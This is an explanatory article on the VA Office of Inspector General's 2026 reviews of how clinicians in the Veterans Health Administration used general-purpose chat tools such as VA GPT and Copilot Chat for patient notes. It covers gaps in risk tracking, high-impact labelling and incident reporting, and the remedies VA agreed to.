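The VA Office of Inspector General began a national review of generative AI in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) on 14 October 2025. It lists the review as congressionally mandated and does not attribute it to any particular incident. Three months later, the inspectors thought the problem serious enough to publish a short memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), before they had finished the review.

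The health service had authorised two general-purpose chat tools, VA's own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for use with patients' information. A clinician could paste in clinical information, type a prompt, and use the answer to support a medical decision or copy it into the patient's record. Neither tool could search the web at the time, so their medical information was out of date.

The inspectors found no formal mechanism to "identify, track, or resolve" the risks. VA's chief AI officer and the acting director of its three-person National AI Institute were driving the work on AI for health care through an informal collaboration. Neither of their teams had coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when introducing the chat tools for clinical use, although the centre shares responsibility for overseeing the health service's patient-safety programmes.

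VA's press secretary replied that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions about care, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). Banks offer the same defence for credit memos. Neither VA nor the banks gave figures on how many errors their staff catch.

The VA Office of Inspector General published its final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), on 11 June. VA could not measure how widely clinicians used the tools for patient care, so the inspectors looked at an internal application where staff shared prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, with 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising information and six for other tasks. Keen users chose to upload these prompts, so the 59% is not an estimate of the clinical share of all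 use, but it does show that clinical use was more than a rare accident.

VA's AI teams knew about this use and encouraged it. They gave presentations on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for writing clinical documents with VA GPT. The health service's digital office had also drafted guidance on appropriate clinical use. But the patient-safety centre's AI lead told the inspectors about only one meeting with that office on AI, and said further attempts to contact it had not led to a joint working group.

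### How office software became clinical

VA introduced REACH VET as a clinical project. Before the model listed any veterans, VA had decided what it was for, which office would run it and who at each hospital would act on its lists. VA GPT, by contrast, was office software that the information technology department introduced.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) measured the success of its chat assistant, VA GPT, differently from that of a narrow model. Its AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), reports that VA GPT users said it saved them two to three hours a week, and that 70% of respondents said it improved their job satisfaction. In the same table, STORM, a model that helps clinicians manage the risks of opioids, is associated with 22% lower mortality.

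A doctor who pastes the transcript of a visit into VA GPT and asks for a note is using it for clinical work. Hours saved are a sensible measure for a tool that drafts emails, but less so for this use. Nobody has to buy, install or approve anything before a doctor can use VA GPT this way, so a hospital committee that reviews new clinical systems would have no new system to review.

The same thing can happen with tools VA never chose. A slide by librarians at the Department of Veterans Affairs lists VA GPT and Copilot as approved, and Perplexity and OpenEvidence as only allowed. It says staff can use "Whatever pops up and isn't blocked!" but adds that allowed does not mean approved. The librarians sensibly urge staff to check the output, but it is hard to see how VA could monitor the clinical use of every tool it has not blocked.

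### Why the inventory and the high-impact rules did not catch it

The inventory did include VA GPT, so an auditor checking coverage would have found it. MeriTalk reports that the 2025 edition described it as a chat interface to help employees with administrative tasks, with more than 95,000 users. That description was accurate but incomplete, because an inventory records the owner's intended purpose, and employees can use a chat tool for other purposes. Someone could have discovered those other purposes in an afternoon by reading the 135 shared prompts.

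Federal rules on *high-impact* AI should have been a stronger check. A 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as health and safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its users and arrange human oversight.

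VA often applied such labels to its AI. It had more AI that could affect safety or rights than all other agencies combined, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). In the 2025 inventory, it rated 215 of 367 entries as high-impact. These included its pilot of AI scribes and, as Military Times reports, the public chatbot that helps veterans find information on VA's website. VA GPT and Copilot Chat were not among them, even though most of the clinical prompts that staff shared were for much the same job as the scribe's.

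VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that using the chat tools was like using a search engine, and that users were responsible for what they did with the results. The VA Office of Inspector General called the analogy flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record. VA rated the scribe as high-impact even though doctors review its drafts. That rating weakens a more plausible argument VA could have made, that a draft is not "a principal basis" for a decision if a doctor reviews it first.

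In its memorandum, the budget office also told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One VA leader took this guidance as an instruction to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". In an email published by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025), VA's chief AI officer told colleagues that the memorandum kept many of the earlier requirements in a slimmer form, and that overall they should keep doing what they were doing. The leaders therefore had some support for a light approach, although the memorandum also required precautions in proportion to the risk.

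VA's oversight of AI depended too much on the "high-impact" label. VA promised in its strategy that every high-impact system would meet the new federal standards, and that regional bodies would govern high-impact AI in health care. A tool without the label would be subject to neither requirement. The inventory also had a category for systems that an agency had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. VA put nothing in it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). If VA had put the chat tools there, someone would have had to consider their clinical use before deciding they were not high-impact.

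### 180,000 reports and no mention of AI

The health service's incident system could have revealed problems after they occurred. Staff use it to report medical errors and near misses, and it receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched the system for any mention of AI and found none.

This is weak evidence that the chat tools were safe. VA had 138 AI systems of all kinds in active use, 107 of its deployed and pilot systems were for health and medicine, and it would be surprising if none had ever contributed to a near miss. More likely, staff were not recording AI's part in events. The form had no category for AI, and the patient-safety centre's AI lead said that a safety manager might classify an event by what happened to the patient. If a chat tool left an allergy out of a summary and a doctor then prescribed the wrong drug, the manager might record only a drug reaction.

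Investigators also could not use the records to find out whether AI was involved, because nothing in a note showed whether AI had written it. In 2025 the centre had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes, but the request had not led to a decision.

Evaluators checked REACH VET, VA's narrow model, by comparing its lists with death certificates and records of suicide attempts, so they never depended on incident reports. Chat tools have no such outcome to compare with. VA therefore needed incident reports more for chat tools than for REACH VET, but its reporting system was not ready for them.

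The inspectors found that VA could not have known whether chat tools were harming patients, but this evidence does not prove that one harmed a patient. They reviewed policies and documents and interviewed leaders, but did not audit notes. Task & Purpose observed that the January memorandum gave no specific cases of patients at risk. The final report's error rates come from the sentence-by-sentence study of AI notes with an author at Tortus AI, and that study did not test VA's tools or the prompts its clinicians used.

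VA could test the 56 shared prompts that write notes by running each one on 30 simulated visits. Clinicians would then have 1,680 notes to check, which would take about 140 hours at five minutes each. Thirty notes per prompt are too few to measure a low error rate, but enough to identify prompts that often produce errors.

The inspectors used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used standardised, peer-reviewed prompts and checked the output against the originals. VA, by contrast, had no central process for evaluating the prompts used to generate patients' notes.

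### What VA has agreed to do

The January memorandum had some effect before the final report appeared. VA gave the patient-safety centre a place on the health service's AI assessment subcommittee, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the incident system and teach staff to report AI-related events.

In June the inspectors recommended that the health service define which clinical uses of chat tools it permits, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to those tools, and build AI into its existing safety programmes. The health service agreed with the first recommendation in principle and with the other two in full. It aims to complete all three by April 2027, fifteen months after the memorandum. Clinicians can keep using the tools in the meantime, and the tools keep changing. Before the final report came out, the health service told the inspectors that Copilot Chat could now search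 the web.

The planned guidance is to cover testing before use, monitoring and training for particular uses, which would give a chat tool some of the safeguards REACH VET had from the start. It is also to include penalties for inappropriate use, which could discourage staff from pasting patients' details into the wrong tool. But the penalties could also discourage staff from reporting incidents. For example, a nurse who finds a wrong dose in a summary she made with an unapproved prompt would have to disclose her own misuse to report the error. The Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events. VA will probably need something similar if it wants staff to report incidents under its new AI category.
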